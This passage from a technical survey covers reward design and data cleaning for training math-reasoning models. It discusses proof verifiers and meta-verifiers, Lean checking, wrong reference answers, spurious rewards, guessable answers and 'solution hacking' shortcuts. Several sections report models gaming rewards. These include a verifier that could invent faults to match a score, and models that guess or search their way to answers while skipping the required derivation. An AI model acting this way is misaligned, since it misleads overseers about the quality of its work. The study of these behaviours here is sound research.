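The alternative to conversion is to leave the problem unchanged and grade the whole proof. Shao, Luo and colleagues built a training system around this idea in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). From the forum Art of Problem Solving, they collected 17,503 problems that explicitly ask for a proof, mostly from olympiads and national team selection tests. An existing DeepSeek model wrote proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with small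 errors or omissions, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one.

The researchers used these scores to train a verifier, a language model that reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score. It does not receive a reference solution. Its reward is 1 minus the distance between its score and the expert's, so if it gives 1 to a proof that the expert scored 0.5, its reward is 0.5.

A verifier can earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. The researchers therefore trained another model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores for proofs remained as accurate.

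The verifier then supplied the rewards for training a model to write proofs. That model also has to grade its own work, and its reward is

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment)

The quality of the self-assessment depends on how close the model's own score is to the verifier's and on whether the faults it names are real. With accurate lists of faults, this gives:

| Verifier's score | Model's own score | Reward |
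|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model therefore gets a higher reward for admitting that its proof failed than for claiming that it succeeded. With a final-answer reward, an attempt that ends in "I could not prove this" gets no reward.

As the proofs improved, their faults became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. For each new proof, the researchers ran the verifier many times and had the meta-verifier check every reported fault. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reports that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If it confirmed no faults, the proof got a score of 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human scoring entirely.

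The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO. At the 2024 Chinese olympiad, it solved four of six and earned partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for American and Canadian undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's grades.

The scores did require a lot of computation. For each hard problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, or 4,096 checks before any revision. It then paired each of the best 64 proofs with eight of the reports from its checks and wrote a revised proof for each pair, 512 in total. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passed all 64 checks.

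Passing 64 checks is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model that wrote the proof also runs every check and may overlook the same gap each time.

The automatic grader in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* is given a reference solution and a marking guide, and its average scores for different models closely followed those of human experts. Yet it accepted a proof that inferred B ≥ C from A ≥ B and A ≥ C, and gave no credit for an unusual proof that an expert had scored 6 out of 7. Grading is harder without a reference solution. When five models had to assign individual proofs one of four grades without one, the best model chose the right grade only 54% of the time.

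### Formal proofs

If the model writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check every step, so no grader has to judge the proof. In *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026), the model gives one command at a time, and Lean either returns what remains to be proved or reports a failure. Lean rejects invalid steps, so the main risk is that the formal statement differs from the original problem. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) gives an example in which children share 12 candies and each gets 4. The formal version required only that the number of children divide 12, so a model could prove 1, 2, 4, 6 or 12 as well as the correct answer, 3.

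The other difficulty is that most problems exist only in ordinary language. Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Mathesis*, note that most systems still need experts to write the formal statements, and they trained a model to translate problems into formal language. Developers can also translate problems in bulk. *Advancing Theorem Proving in LLMs through Large-Scale Synthetic Data* describes generating 8 million formal statements with proofs from school and undergraduate problems.

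Models also need special training to write formal proofs. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that general reasoning models do much worse at this than specialized ones. In *TheoremBench* (2026), the best small open models proved only about 5% of the main theorems in 64 tries, though one reached 26% when given the earlier results it needed. Larger systems can solve hard problems. Axiom Prover, the top entry on a public leaderboard run by Lean, has solved 264 problems.

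A developer can also combine a formal proof with a short answer. *RePro* (2026) describes a procedure in which a model first proves a result formally, and a program then copies the final answer from the verified proof without further calculation. For a converted proof problem, this would require the model to prove the value as well as find it, provided that the formal statement includes both that the constant works and that it is the largest possible.

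### Cost, error and coverage

| Approach | Cost of checking one attempt | Typical error | Proof problems it can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | none | none | none |
| Ask for a value | one short comparison | rewards a value without a proof | those with a constant, bound or list |
| Ask whether the statement is true | one short comparison | rewards half of all blind guesses | almost all |
| Grade with a language model | at least one long response | misses gaps or rejects unusual proofs | almost all |
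| Check in Lean | one run of Lean | accepts a proof of the wrong statement | those with a correct translation |

If a verifier wrote 5,000 tokens about each attempt, grading the five million attempts in a run like R1-Zero's would take 25 billion tokens, about 50 times as many as the small answer-checking model in *CoSineVerifier* would write. DeepSeek could afford to grade proofs this way, but a university group probably could not.

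If a developer can check only final answers, converting a proof problem makes the most sense when the answer is hard to find without working out most of the proof. The problem whose answer is the sum 4,151,879,777 is a good candidate. An inequality whose best constant appears at a = b = c, or a claim whose converted answer is 0 or 1, is usually better dropped or saved for a system that reads the proof.

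## Finding and correcting wrong reference answers

A wrong reference answer makes even a well-posed problem with a short answer harmful, because the checker then rewards wrong attempts. Developers can ask experts to correct these answers or filter out the affected problems. Both approaches usually rely on other models to find the errors.

### Where wrong answers come from

Wrong answers can enter a collection in at least four ways:

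| Cause | Example | Stored answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake in the source | The author counts the divisors of 36 in pairs and counts 6 twice | 10 | 9 |
| Faulty extraction | A program loses the exponent in 2¹⁰, the number of subsets of a ten-element set | 210 | 1024 |
| Mistranslation | A population of 100 triples in the Chinese original but doubles in the English version | 300 | 200 |
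| Rewrite that kept the old answer | The original answer was 3/8, but the new question asks for numerator plus denominator | 3/8 | 11 |

*AceReason-Nemotron* attributes many of the wrong questions and answers in NuminaMath, a large public collection, to software that turned scanned pages and websites into text. The AceReason developers inspected problems that DeepSeek-R1 never solved and often found ambiguous wording or scanning errors.

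Few mathematics training sets have a measured error rate. *RREDCoT* (2026), which describes a training method for reasoning models, reports a manual inspection of a set derived from the public collection open-rs. The inspection found "an error rate of 15", presumably 15%, although most of the problems came from already curated sets. Nearly all the problems that looked easy but were labeled "Hard" and had no written solution had wrong answers. They may have been labeled "Hard" only because no correct solution could match the stored answer.

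Removing easy problems therefore tends to increase the share of wrong answers. Late in training, Shang and colleagues dropped every problem that their model solved in all eight attempts, which cut their set from 42,000 to 17,300. Suppose 2% of the original set, or 840 problems, had wrong reference answers. If the model failed to match each of these answers at least once in its eight attempts, all 840 problems would remain, and their share would rise to 4.9%.

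### What one wrong answer does

Suppose seven of eight attempts at the divisor problem give 9 and one gives 10, which matches the wrong reference answer. The mistaken attempt is the only one rewarded in its group, so it gets an advantage of +2.65, and each correct attempt gets −0.38. With the right reference answer, each advantage would have the same size but the opposite sign, so the error reverses the update.

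The formula for J, the learning signal left after checker errors, also shows that wrong reference answers can harm training. On a problem with a wrong reference answer, every correct attempt goes unrewarded, so the false-negative rate is 1 and J can't be above zero. When J is below zero, wrong solutions spread until they dominate, according to the mathematical model by Rad and colleagues. But if 5% of a collection's reference answers are wrong and the checker makes no other errors, the average J is still at least 0.90, so training on the other problems can outweigh the damage.

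A wrong answer that no attempt matches only wastes computing time, as with faulty integer conversions. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call such answers inactive, and call a wrong answer active if the model sometimes produces it. In the table above, 210 is probably inactive, because no sensible method of counting subsets leads to it. The answer 10 is active for a model that sometimes counts 6 twice, and 3/8 is active for a model that sometimes forgets the final addition.

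Some newer training formulas make even inactive wrong reference answers harmful. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) tests formulas that also train the model on groups in which every attempt fails. One of them, which gives each failed attempt an advantage of −1, raised accuracy on number puzzles to about 80%, compared with 74% for GRPO. But if the reference answer is wrong and no attempt matches it, this formula makes every correct solution less likely.

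### Flagging answers for experts

*Seed-Thinking-v1.5* describes a procedure that uses models to find suspicious answers and people to correct them:

1. Remove problems with incomplete statements, inconsistent notation or unclear questions.
2. Have an older model answer each problem several times, and drop the problems it always gets right.
3. Have stronger reasoning models answer each remaining problem several times.
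4. Flag a problem if their answers disagree with the reference answer and either agree with each other or took very little reasoning.
5. Have human experts check the flagged problems and make sure that the reference answers are correct.

The agreement in step 4 helps separate wrong reference answers from hard problems. Suppose only two of 16 attempts match the reference answer. If the other 14 give many different answers, the problem is probably hard. If all 14 give the same answer, the reference answer may well be wrong. Very short reasoning in those 14 attempts also suggests a wrong reference answer, because it is a sign that the problem is easy, and strong models rarely fail easy problems.

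The procedure needs experts because many flags are false alarms. As an illustration, take 100,000 problems, 5% of which have wrong reference answers. Suppose the models flag 70% of the wrong answers and 4% of the right ones:

| | Wrong reference answer | Right reference answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 3,500 | 3,800 | 7,300 |

Only 3,500 of the 7,300 flags, or 48%, point to real errors, because 4% of correct answers are also flagged and there are 19 times as many correct answers as wrong ones. The share of flags that point to real errors depends on what proportion of the reference answers are wrong. With the same flag rates, it would be 76% if 15% of the answers were wrong, but 15% if 1% were wrong.

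It matters a great deal what the developer does with the flagged problems:

| Treatment of flagged problems | Problems left | Wrong answers left | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them unchanged | 100,000 | 5,000 | 5.0% |
| Have experts correct them | 100,000 | 1,500 | 1.5% |
| Drop them | 92,700 | 1,500 | 1.6% |
| Store the models' answer instead | 100,000 | at least 5,300 | at least 5.3% |

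The last row assumes that the models are wrong whenever they disagree with a correct reference answer. Automatic correction then fixes at most 3,500 wrong answers and replaces 3,800 correct ones with wrong ones, so the collection has more wrong answers than before. Dropping the flagged problems leaves the collection almost as free of wrong answers as expert review would, but it also removes 3,800 problems whose answers were correct.

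Some false alarms occur when the models answer correctly but the checker fails to recognize an equivalent answer, or when the question has several correct answers. Zhu and Kang found both causes when they rechecked roughly 15,300 model answers that earlier researchers had labeled incorrect. In an initial sample of 20, eight were correct. Their full procedure removed 16.4% of the answers. A developer can avoid many of these false alarms by comparing answers with a more flexible checker before sending them to experts.

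### Filters that drop the problem

Expert review is expensive, so many developers drop a problem if a model can't reproduce its reference answer. For Big-Math, Albalak and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B attempt each problem 64 times, about 30 million attempts in total. The much larger Llama-3.1-405B attempted a smaller selection five to eight times. They kept a problem if any attempt by either model matched the reference answer. They exempted four collections that came with separate answers and contributed 17,985 problems to the dataset.

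Shang and colleagues used a stricter rule for their forum problems. Qwen3-32B answered each problem 16 times, and at least two answers had to match. *AceReason-Nemotron* describes an even stricter rule, which required the most common answer in up to eight attempts by DeepSeek-R1 to be correct.

All these rules discard some correctly labeled problems. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, the chance of no match in 16 attempts is 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.44, and the chance of exactly one is 16 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.37. Requiring at least two matches therefore discards 81% of such problems. At a solve rate of 20%, it discards 14% (0.03 + 0.11).

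| Share of attempts that match | Discarded if 1 match in 64 is required | 2 in 16 | 5 in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 53% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 4% | 81% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | under 0.1% | 14% | 99% |
| 50% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 64% |

(The last column is a strict version of the majority rule. In practice, wrong answers often differ from each other, so the right answer can be the most common one with fewer than five matches.)

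The table also applies to wrong reference answers, because the filters depend only on how often a model's attempts match the reference answer. If a model gives the same wrong answer as the reference in 1% of its attempts, the problem has a 47% chance of being kept under the Big-Math rule, but only a 1% chance under the rule that Shang and colleagues used. A more lenient filter therefore keeps more hard problems but also more wrong reference answers.

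A stronger model eases this trade-off. If it solves a hard problem 50% of the time instead of 5%, the two-match rule almost never discards the problem, and the model is usually less likely to repeat a mistake in the reference answer. Albalak and colleagues suggest using a stronger model that specializes in mathematics. Combining the two-match rule with the agreement test from *Seed-Thinking-v1.5* would also help. If two answers match the reference and 14 agree on a different answer, the problem passes the two-match rule but fails the agreement test.

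### Mistakes that models share

These methods can't detect a wrong answer that the checking models also produce. If the reference answer to the divisor problem is incorrectly listed as 10 and the models usually output 10, their agreement seems to confirm it. Albalak and colleagues acknowledge that a common mistake can pass their filter, and that a model may match a reference answer only because the problem was in its training data.

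Such a filter also changes which wrong answers remain. Suppose 5,000 reference answers are wrong, and the checking model sometimes makes the same mistake on 500 of these problems. If the filter keeps those 500 and drops the other 4,500, it removes 90% of the errors. But the remaining 500 are all active for the checking model, and probably for similar models too, while the errors it removed would mostly have wasted computing time.

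Using a model to check a reference answer risks circularity, especially when the answer also came from a model, as it did for many forum problems in OpenMathReasoning. A related model may agree with a wrong answer because it has the same weakness. A model from another developer may make different mistakes, although many developers train on the same websites.

Experts should therefore also check a random sample of the problems that the models did not flag. If they find no errors in 300 problems, the error rate among unflagged problems is probably below 1%. The sample can show whether the models have missed many errors, though it can't identify the errors outside it.

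### Correcting answers during training

Yang and colleagues proposed a way to correct reference answers without experts, using the model being trained. They noticed that early in training, the model's most common answers improved about equally fast on problems with right and wrong reference answers. They attribute this to learning from correctly labeled problems carrying over to similar ones. Later, improvement on the mislabeled problems fell behind.

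Their method, online label refinement, therefore waits for several passes through the training set. It then replaces a reference answer with the model's most common answer if two conditions hold:

- The share of attempts that give the model's most common answer has risen over the passes, by more than a set amount per pass.
- The same answer has also been the most common one over the passes so far.

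Suppose the share of attempts that answer 9 to the divisor problem is 40%, 45%, 55%, 60% and 70% over five passes. The best-fitting line rises by 7.5 percentage points per pass, which is above the 5-point threshold that worked best in most tests, so the method replaces the reference answer of 10 with 9.

The researchers tested this method on 800 problems from DAPO-Math-17K after making half the reference answers wrong. With inactive wrong answers, the method raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 36.1 to 44.9. With active ones, it raised the score from 35.5 to 41.9, and more than 90% of the answers it selected were correct. When only 10% of the reference answers were wrong, which may be closer to the rate in real collections, the gain was 5.8 points with active wrong answers and 0.4 with inactive ones.

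A mistake that the model makes more and more often can also meet both conditions, so the method doesn't solve the circularity problem. The method also needs enough correct answers to start with. When 90% of the answers were wrong and active, its average score was 25.1, hardly better than the untrained model's 24.8.

### The dispute over how much wrong answers hurt

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, reported that training can work well even when the rewards are wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, with several kinds of reward:

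| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the untrained model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any boxed answer | 13.8 |

The researchers found that wrong and random rewards rarely helped models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo, and sometimes made them worse. So there is still reason to correct reference answers.

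Zhu and Kang rechecked the supposedly wrong answers in this experiment and argue that at least 16% were correct. They then trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems, all with incorrect answers. Its accuracy was lower than that of a model trained on correct answers, by 9.0% on MATH-500, 10.0% on AIME problems and 8.5% on AMC problems. Training on incorrect answers was no better than rewarding any boxed answer.

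Training also reinforced the model's mistakes. The model earned 149% more reward on the incorrect answers than on correct ones, because they were mistakes it already tended to make. The trained model did better than the untrained one with a single attempt per test problem but solved up to 6.1% fewer problems with several attempts, so it had become more consistent but not able to solve more problems.

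Other experiments suggest that training can tolerate a lot of random error. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested this on programming tasks by varying how often a checker wrongly accepted or rejected solutions. The highest average score on the programs' tests was 0.892 when both error rates were 5%, and 0.869 when both were 30%. It was still 0.781 when both were 50%, even though the rewards then carried no information about which programs were correct, so most of the score must have another source, such as the model's ability before training. These figures are also the highest from each run, so they don't show any later decline.

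### Why Qwen models improve without correct rewards

Shao and colleagues trace much of the effect to a habit that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had before training. In 65% of its answers to MATH-500, it wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. It was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. After training, even with wrong or random rewards, it wrote code in roughly 90% or more of its answers. The researchers also produced much of the gain without training, by making each answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised the model's accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%.

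The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%, because that model had no such habit. One OLMo model already wrote code in 98% of its answers but was right only 21% of the time with code and 40% without it, so strengthening that habit would make it less accurate.

Random rewards can strengthen a model's habit because GRPO caps how much an update can change a probability. The rewards favor no solution on average, but with the cap, updates tend to favor text that was already likely. Suppose a probability can rise or fall by at most 20% of its value. Text with a probability of 0.05 can rise only to 0.06, while text with a probability of 0.9 can't reach its upper limit of 1.08, so the cap never stops it from rising. The limit on decreases still applies to both. When Shao and colleagues removed the cap, the model no longer improved reliably.

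*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly concludes that capped updates with random rewards mainly change how varied a model's outputs are. This change can make a model settle on a poor solution as easily as a good one, so random rewards can't replace correct ones.

Another possible explanation is that the models had memorized the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this field to data contamination, meaning that models had seen test questions before. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches for the parts of a Qwen model that switch it from reasoning to recall. To find leaked questions, it selects those that the model answered wrongly before training and correctly afterward. This would also select questions that the model had learned to solve, so it is weak evidence of leakage by itself.

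Results on newer problems fit the contamination explanation better. On the 2025 AIME, which took place after the models' training data ended, Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards clearly helped more than the others, which changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Both explanations may be partly right, since the Python habit helps on old test problems whether or not the model remembers them. Heckel and colleagues chose a Llama model for their experiments on MATH because either cause could distort a comparison with Qwen models.

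### Why the kind of error matters

Yang and colleagues compared active and inactive errors directly, using Qwen3-4B-Base and the same 800 problems. These are its average scores on the six mathematics tests without any correction:

| Share of wrong reference answers | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

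With 90% inactive errors, the model had only 80 useful problems but still improved on its initial score of 24.8, whereas with 90% active errors it fell below that score. The difference between inactive and active errors is small in the middle rows but was larger on tests of science and general knowledge. At 50%, for instance, the average on those tests was 57.2 with inactive errors and 49.1 with active ones.

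The active errors in this experiment may be more harmful than real ones. The researchers replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers that the model had just given, so the errors changed along with the model's mistakes. A real error in a reference answer stays the same, so a model that stops giving that wrong answer is no longer rewarded for it.

Random answers can do more damage than answers that the model can't produce. When Zhu and Kang used random numbers as reference answers, accuracy fell 6.7% to 27.8% below that of the untrained model. Perhaps a few attempts matched the random numbers by chance and got very large advantages. In a group of 16, a single match gets an advantage of +3.87, however poor its reasoning.

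In their survey, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from errors depends less on their number than on whether the model can find and repeat them. They consider the evidence strong only in a narrow range of experiments. In mathematics, most of these experiments use errors that researchers created, and it is unclear how closely these errors resemble the ones in a collection such as open-rs.

Changing the training formula doesn't seem to be a good substitute for correcting the answers. Zhu and Kang tried five modified versions of GRPO with half the reference answers wrong. All five, including one that was given the true error rate, ended 3.1% to 7.3% below ordinary GRPO with correct answers. An average error rate doesn't identify which answers are wrong, so a formula that uses it can't stop the model from learning a particular mistake.

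## Testing a rewritten problem before training on it

A rewritten problem can read well and still have a reference answer that is wrong or easy to guess. Developers can catch many of these faults with a few tests before training. The test for equivalence with the original problem comes first, because the other tests compare a model's answers with the reference answer and are of little use if that answer is wrong.

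### Solving both versions

The equivalence test checks that the original problem and the rewrite lead to the same result:

1. A model solves the original several times without seeing the stored answer, and the developer takes its most common answer.
2. A model solves the rewrite in the same way, without seeing the original.
3. A program applies the conversion to the answer from step 1. If the rewrite asks for m + n, for instance, 5/3 becomes 8.
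4. The program compares this result with the answer from step 2 and with the new reference answer. All three should match.

Here is a rewrite that passes a reading but fails this test:

- Original: "Find all real numbers x with x³ − 6x² + 9x − 4 = 0."
- Rewrite: "Find the sum of the roots of x³ − 6x² + 9x − 4."

The polynomial factors as (x − 1)²(x − 4), so the original problem has the solutions 1 and 4, and the rewriter stores their sum, 5. But many solvers know that the roots of such a cubic add up to the coefficient of x² with its sign changed. That rule gives 6, because it counts the root 1 twice. The test compares 5 with 6 and rejects the rewrite. Asking for the sum of all distinct real solutions would fix the problem's wording.

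When the three values don't all match, the pattern suggests where to look:

| Values that match | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Converted original and reference | The rewrite changed the question or has two readings |
| Converted original and rewrite | The new reference answer is wrong |
| Rewrite and reference | The model got the original wrong, or the original has several answers |

The program should also compare the model's answer to the original problem with the stored answer to that problem. In *DAPO*'s worked example, the correct answer, 11 − 6√2, and the stored answer, 11 − 2√6, both become 19 when rewritten as integers, so comparing only the integers would miss the error.

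Several attempts are necessary because models make mistakes. If a model solves each version 80% of the time, one attempt at each gets both answers right only 64% of the time, so the test rejects more than a third of sound rewrites. If the developer takes the majority answer from five attempts at each, both are right 89% of the time.

A rewritten problem can be faulty even when a model's answer matches the reference answer. Suppose the original problem asks for the volume of an open box made by cutting squares of side x from the corners of a 12-centimeter square sheet, and the answer is x(12 − 2x)². A rewriter who follows the usual method for polynomials asks for the volume at x = 10. The formula gives 640, and a model that substitutes 10 will get the same answer, but nobody can cut four 10-centimeter squares from that sheet. Setting x = 2 gives a possible box with a volume of 128.

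No published training recipe seems to include the full comparison. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) comes closest, in its description of turning science forum posts into questions with short answers. A model tries each rewritten question several times, and the judge used in training grades the attempts. Another step reviews the question, the reference answer and the graded attempts together. If several attempts agree on a different answer, the reference is probably wrong. If a rejected attempt is defensible under another reading, the question is ambiguous. If equivalent answers got different grades, the judge made an error. The procedure doesn't include solving the original, and often it couldn't, because many forum posts have no reference answer. Converted proofs have the same limitation.

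### Guessing without reasoning

Kimi Team's *Kimi k1.5* (January 2025), a report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a test for guessable answers. A model gets eight tries to answer a problem without writing out any reasoning, and the developers drop the problem if any try is right. They also exclude all multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions, because wrong reasoning too often earns a reward on them.

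If a model guessed uniformly at random, the result would depend only on the number of possible answers:

| Possible answers | Chance that at least one of eight guesses is right |
|---|---|
| True or false | 99.6% |
| Four options | 90% |
| Ten options | 57% |
| Integers from −10 to 10 | 32% |
| Integers from 0 to 999 | 0.8% |

By this measure, AIME-style answers are almost impossible to guess, but it doesn't account for some answers being much more common than others, partly because people who write problems prefer numbers that are easy to handle. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 7,399 training problems from MATH and found that 24.4% have an integer from −10 to 10 as the answer. Always answering "2" would be right 2.69% of the time. The ten most common answers together cover 20.6% of the problems. The paper gives this figure as the score for drawing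 one of the ten at random, which can't be right if always answering "2" scores only 2.69%. The eight most common answers must then cover at least 16%, so a model that tried all eight on every problem would get about one problem in six right without reading the problems.

The question often limits the possible answers further. The rank of a 4×4 matrix, for example, can only be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. Reflection AI dropped questions of this type, along with those whose answer is unusually common across the collection, such as 0, 1 or π. It also dropped questions that a model can answer by reciting a formula. The report's example of a good conversion seems to break this last rule, because it changes a request to derive the moment of inertia of a uniform disk into a request for its value, ½MR², which is in most physics textbooks.

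Models don't guess uniformly either. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026), a very small model guessed the answer to a competition problem after a long and useless digression. It probably helped that such answers are usually integers. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports that models tuned to follow instructions avoid round numbers and the ends of a range when they pick a number. If they do the same when guessing answers, eight tries could fail to show that a problem whose answer is 100 is guessable.

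### Problems the guess test removes by mistake

A capable model may answer correctly without written reasoning because it knows the answer or can work it out internally. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the reasoning of four models with filler text and made them answer at once. They still solved 13% to 33% of MATH-500, and the largest model solved the most. Few of these correct answers can be luck, because even the most common answer is rarely right. With the largest model as the guesser, the test would drop about a third of MATH-500 after a single try.

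Losing such problems matters little if the model to be trained is as strong as the guesser, since it would probably find them too easy. It matters more if the guesser is much stronger, because the weaker model might have needed to reason to solve them. For the training set in *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026), small models did the guessing in the same eight-try test, which reduces this risk.

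*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) describes a different rule, used to choose problems for a study of reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model answered each problem directly many times. The researchers removed problems the model got right at least once but only rarely, for example in under 5% of tries. They kept problems it often got right because these were probably just easy. This left 18 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME.

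Both rules have weaknesses. The 5% rule needs many tries, because one success in eight is already a 12.5% success rate. But if answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, then 1,000 uniform random guesses would include the right one on 63% of problems. The rule also keeps problems whose answer is the most obvious guess. If a converted proof asks how many points several circles have in common, a model may guess 1 every time, and the rule would treat the problem as easy but sound.

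It therefore helps to look at all eight guesses. One right guess among seven different wrong ones suggests luck. If nearly all eight are right, someone should check whether the question reveals the answer.

A developer could also keep guessable problems and change the training formula. GRPO gives a rare rewarded attempt a large advantage, even if it was a guess. Wang and colleagues gave every rewarded attempt the same advantage instead. The change raised a half-billion-parameter model's average on eight tests from 34.24 to 36.61, but lowered its score on MATH-500 from 56.6 to 53.6. The average gain for a 3-billion-parameter model was only 0.98 points.

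### Answers already in the question

A program can catch some trivial answers without running a model. For BeyondAIME, a test of 100 new competition-style problems, *Seed-Thinking-v1.5* describes a rule against trivial answers, such as numbers that appear in the problem statement. BeyondAIME's answers are integers, as in the AIME, but have no fixed range.

The same rule is useful for rewritten training problems. It would reject the question whose answer is f(100) = 100. It would also have exposed a second weakness in the cubic example. A solver can read the sum of the roots, 6, from the term −6x² without finding any roots, so the rewrite would be too easy even if the stored answer were 6.

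The rule will also reject some good problems, since small numbers such as 2 and 3 often appear in a statement and may also be the answer. And a rewriter can satisfy the rule without making the problem harder. Asking for f(100) + f(7) changes the answer to 107, which isn't in the statement, but a solver who guesses that f(n) = n still gets it right.

### Shortcuts that end in the right answer

Some problems resist a quick guess but not a longer search. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, a study from August 2026, call this solution hacking. They mean that a model gets the right answer, but at an essential step replaces the derivation that the problem was meant to test with a search, a guess or an unsupported claim. They sort these shortcuts into five strategies and a remainder:

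| Strategy | What the model does | Share of shortcuts in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Formula guessing | assumes a formula and fits or checks it | 44.0% |
| Answer guessing | proposes an answer and checks only that it fits | 24.7% |
| Numerical search | closes in on a value by repeated calculation | 9.1% |
| Pattern guessing | extends a pattern from a few cases | 8.4% |
| Enumeration | tries candidates, often stopping at the first that fits | 7.2% |
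| Other | for example, solves a simpler problem instead | 6.7% |

In one case, a model listed 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 as the first terms of a sequence, guessed a formula based on the golden ratio and checked that it fitted. Another problem gives a 32-digit product of six consecutive primes and asks for the primes. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested nearby numbers until it found six primes with the right product. The researchers also count this as a shortcut, which is debatable because a number has only one prime factorization, so the search does prove the answer.

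Across mathematics, physics and chemistry, the study found shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% at competition level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by experts. For mathematics alone, the figures were 0.5%, 38.3% and 41.3%. These rates include solutions with wrong answers. Among solutions with right answers on the two harder levels, the share with shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, the weakest of the 11 models.

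A panel of language models made these judgments. On 300 solutions that experts had labeled, the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. The researchers treat their shortcut rates as lower bounds, but this is correct only where shortcuts are common enough for the misses to outnumber the false alarms.

They also tried four prompts that discourage shortcuts and let the model decline to answer. These are the results for three models on hard mathematics problems:

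| Prompt | Right answers | Solutions with a shortcut | Right without a shortcut | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.8% | 32.4% | 41.8% | 0% |
| List of forbidden shortcuts | 48.5% | 14.6% | 42.9% | 15.2% |
| Show that the answer is the only one | 48.1% | 12.9% | 42.7% | 18.1% |
| Derive it, unless search is the intended method | 51.5% | 16.9% | 44.6% | 15.0% |
| Name the method before solving | 44.0% | 8.3% | 40.6% | 27.7% |

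The prompts reduced shortcuts by about half or more, while the share of right answers reached without a shortcut barely changed, so most of the right answers that disappeared had depended on shortcuts. The grading accepted any number within 5% of the reference answer, which may have made shortcuts look more successful than they would be in training. An exact integer check would reject most approximations.

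Ren and colleagues suggest that integers may be easier to search for than formulas, though they don't claim to have shown this. If so, converting answers to integers could encourage shortcuts. A developer can check for this by having a judge read solutions to both versions of a problem. If shortcuts are rare for the original but common for the rewrite, the conversion has probably made the derivation unnecessary.

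The researchers also suspect that reinforcement learning causes this behavior, since a model rewarded only for its final answer gains more from guessing than from giving up. They call this a conjecture and ran no training experiment to test it. Their comparison of model versions is inconclusive, because shortcuts became rarer in successive GPT and Gemini models but rose from 20.4% to 35.2% between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

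### Solve rates before and after

The attempts from the equivalence test also give a solve rate for each version, and a large change between them needs an explanation:

| Change after rewriting | Possible fault | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Jump | The rewrite gives a hint, is easy to guess or leaves out the hard part | The checker used to reject correct answers |
| Fall | The rewrite is ambiguous, lacks information or has a wrong reference answer | Lucky guesses no longer succeed, or there is more arithmetic |
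| Fall to almost zero | The reference answer is probably wrong, especially if the attempts agree | The original was easy only because of its options |

The solve rate normally falls when a rewrite removes answer options. A solve rate of 55% on a four-option question corresponds to a true rate of 40% after correcting for lucky guesses, so a solve rate of 40% on the rewritten problem is no cause for concern. A rate of 5% would be concerning, although part of the further drop may be because models had also used the options to eliminate or test answers.

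A small change in a model's solve rate between the original and rewritten versions of a single problem means little. If the model solves both versions half the time and makes 16 attempts at each, chance alone can produce a difference of 35 percentage points. But when the change is averaged over 400 problems converted in the same way, a difference of more than about 2 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

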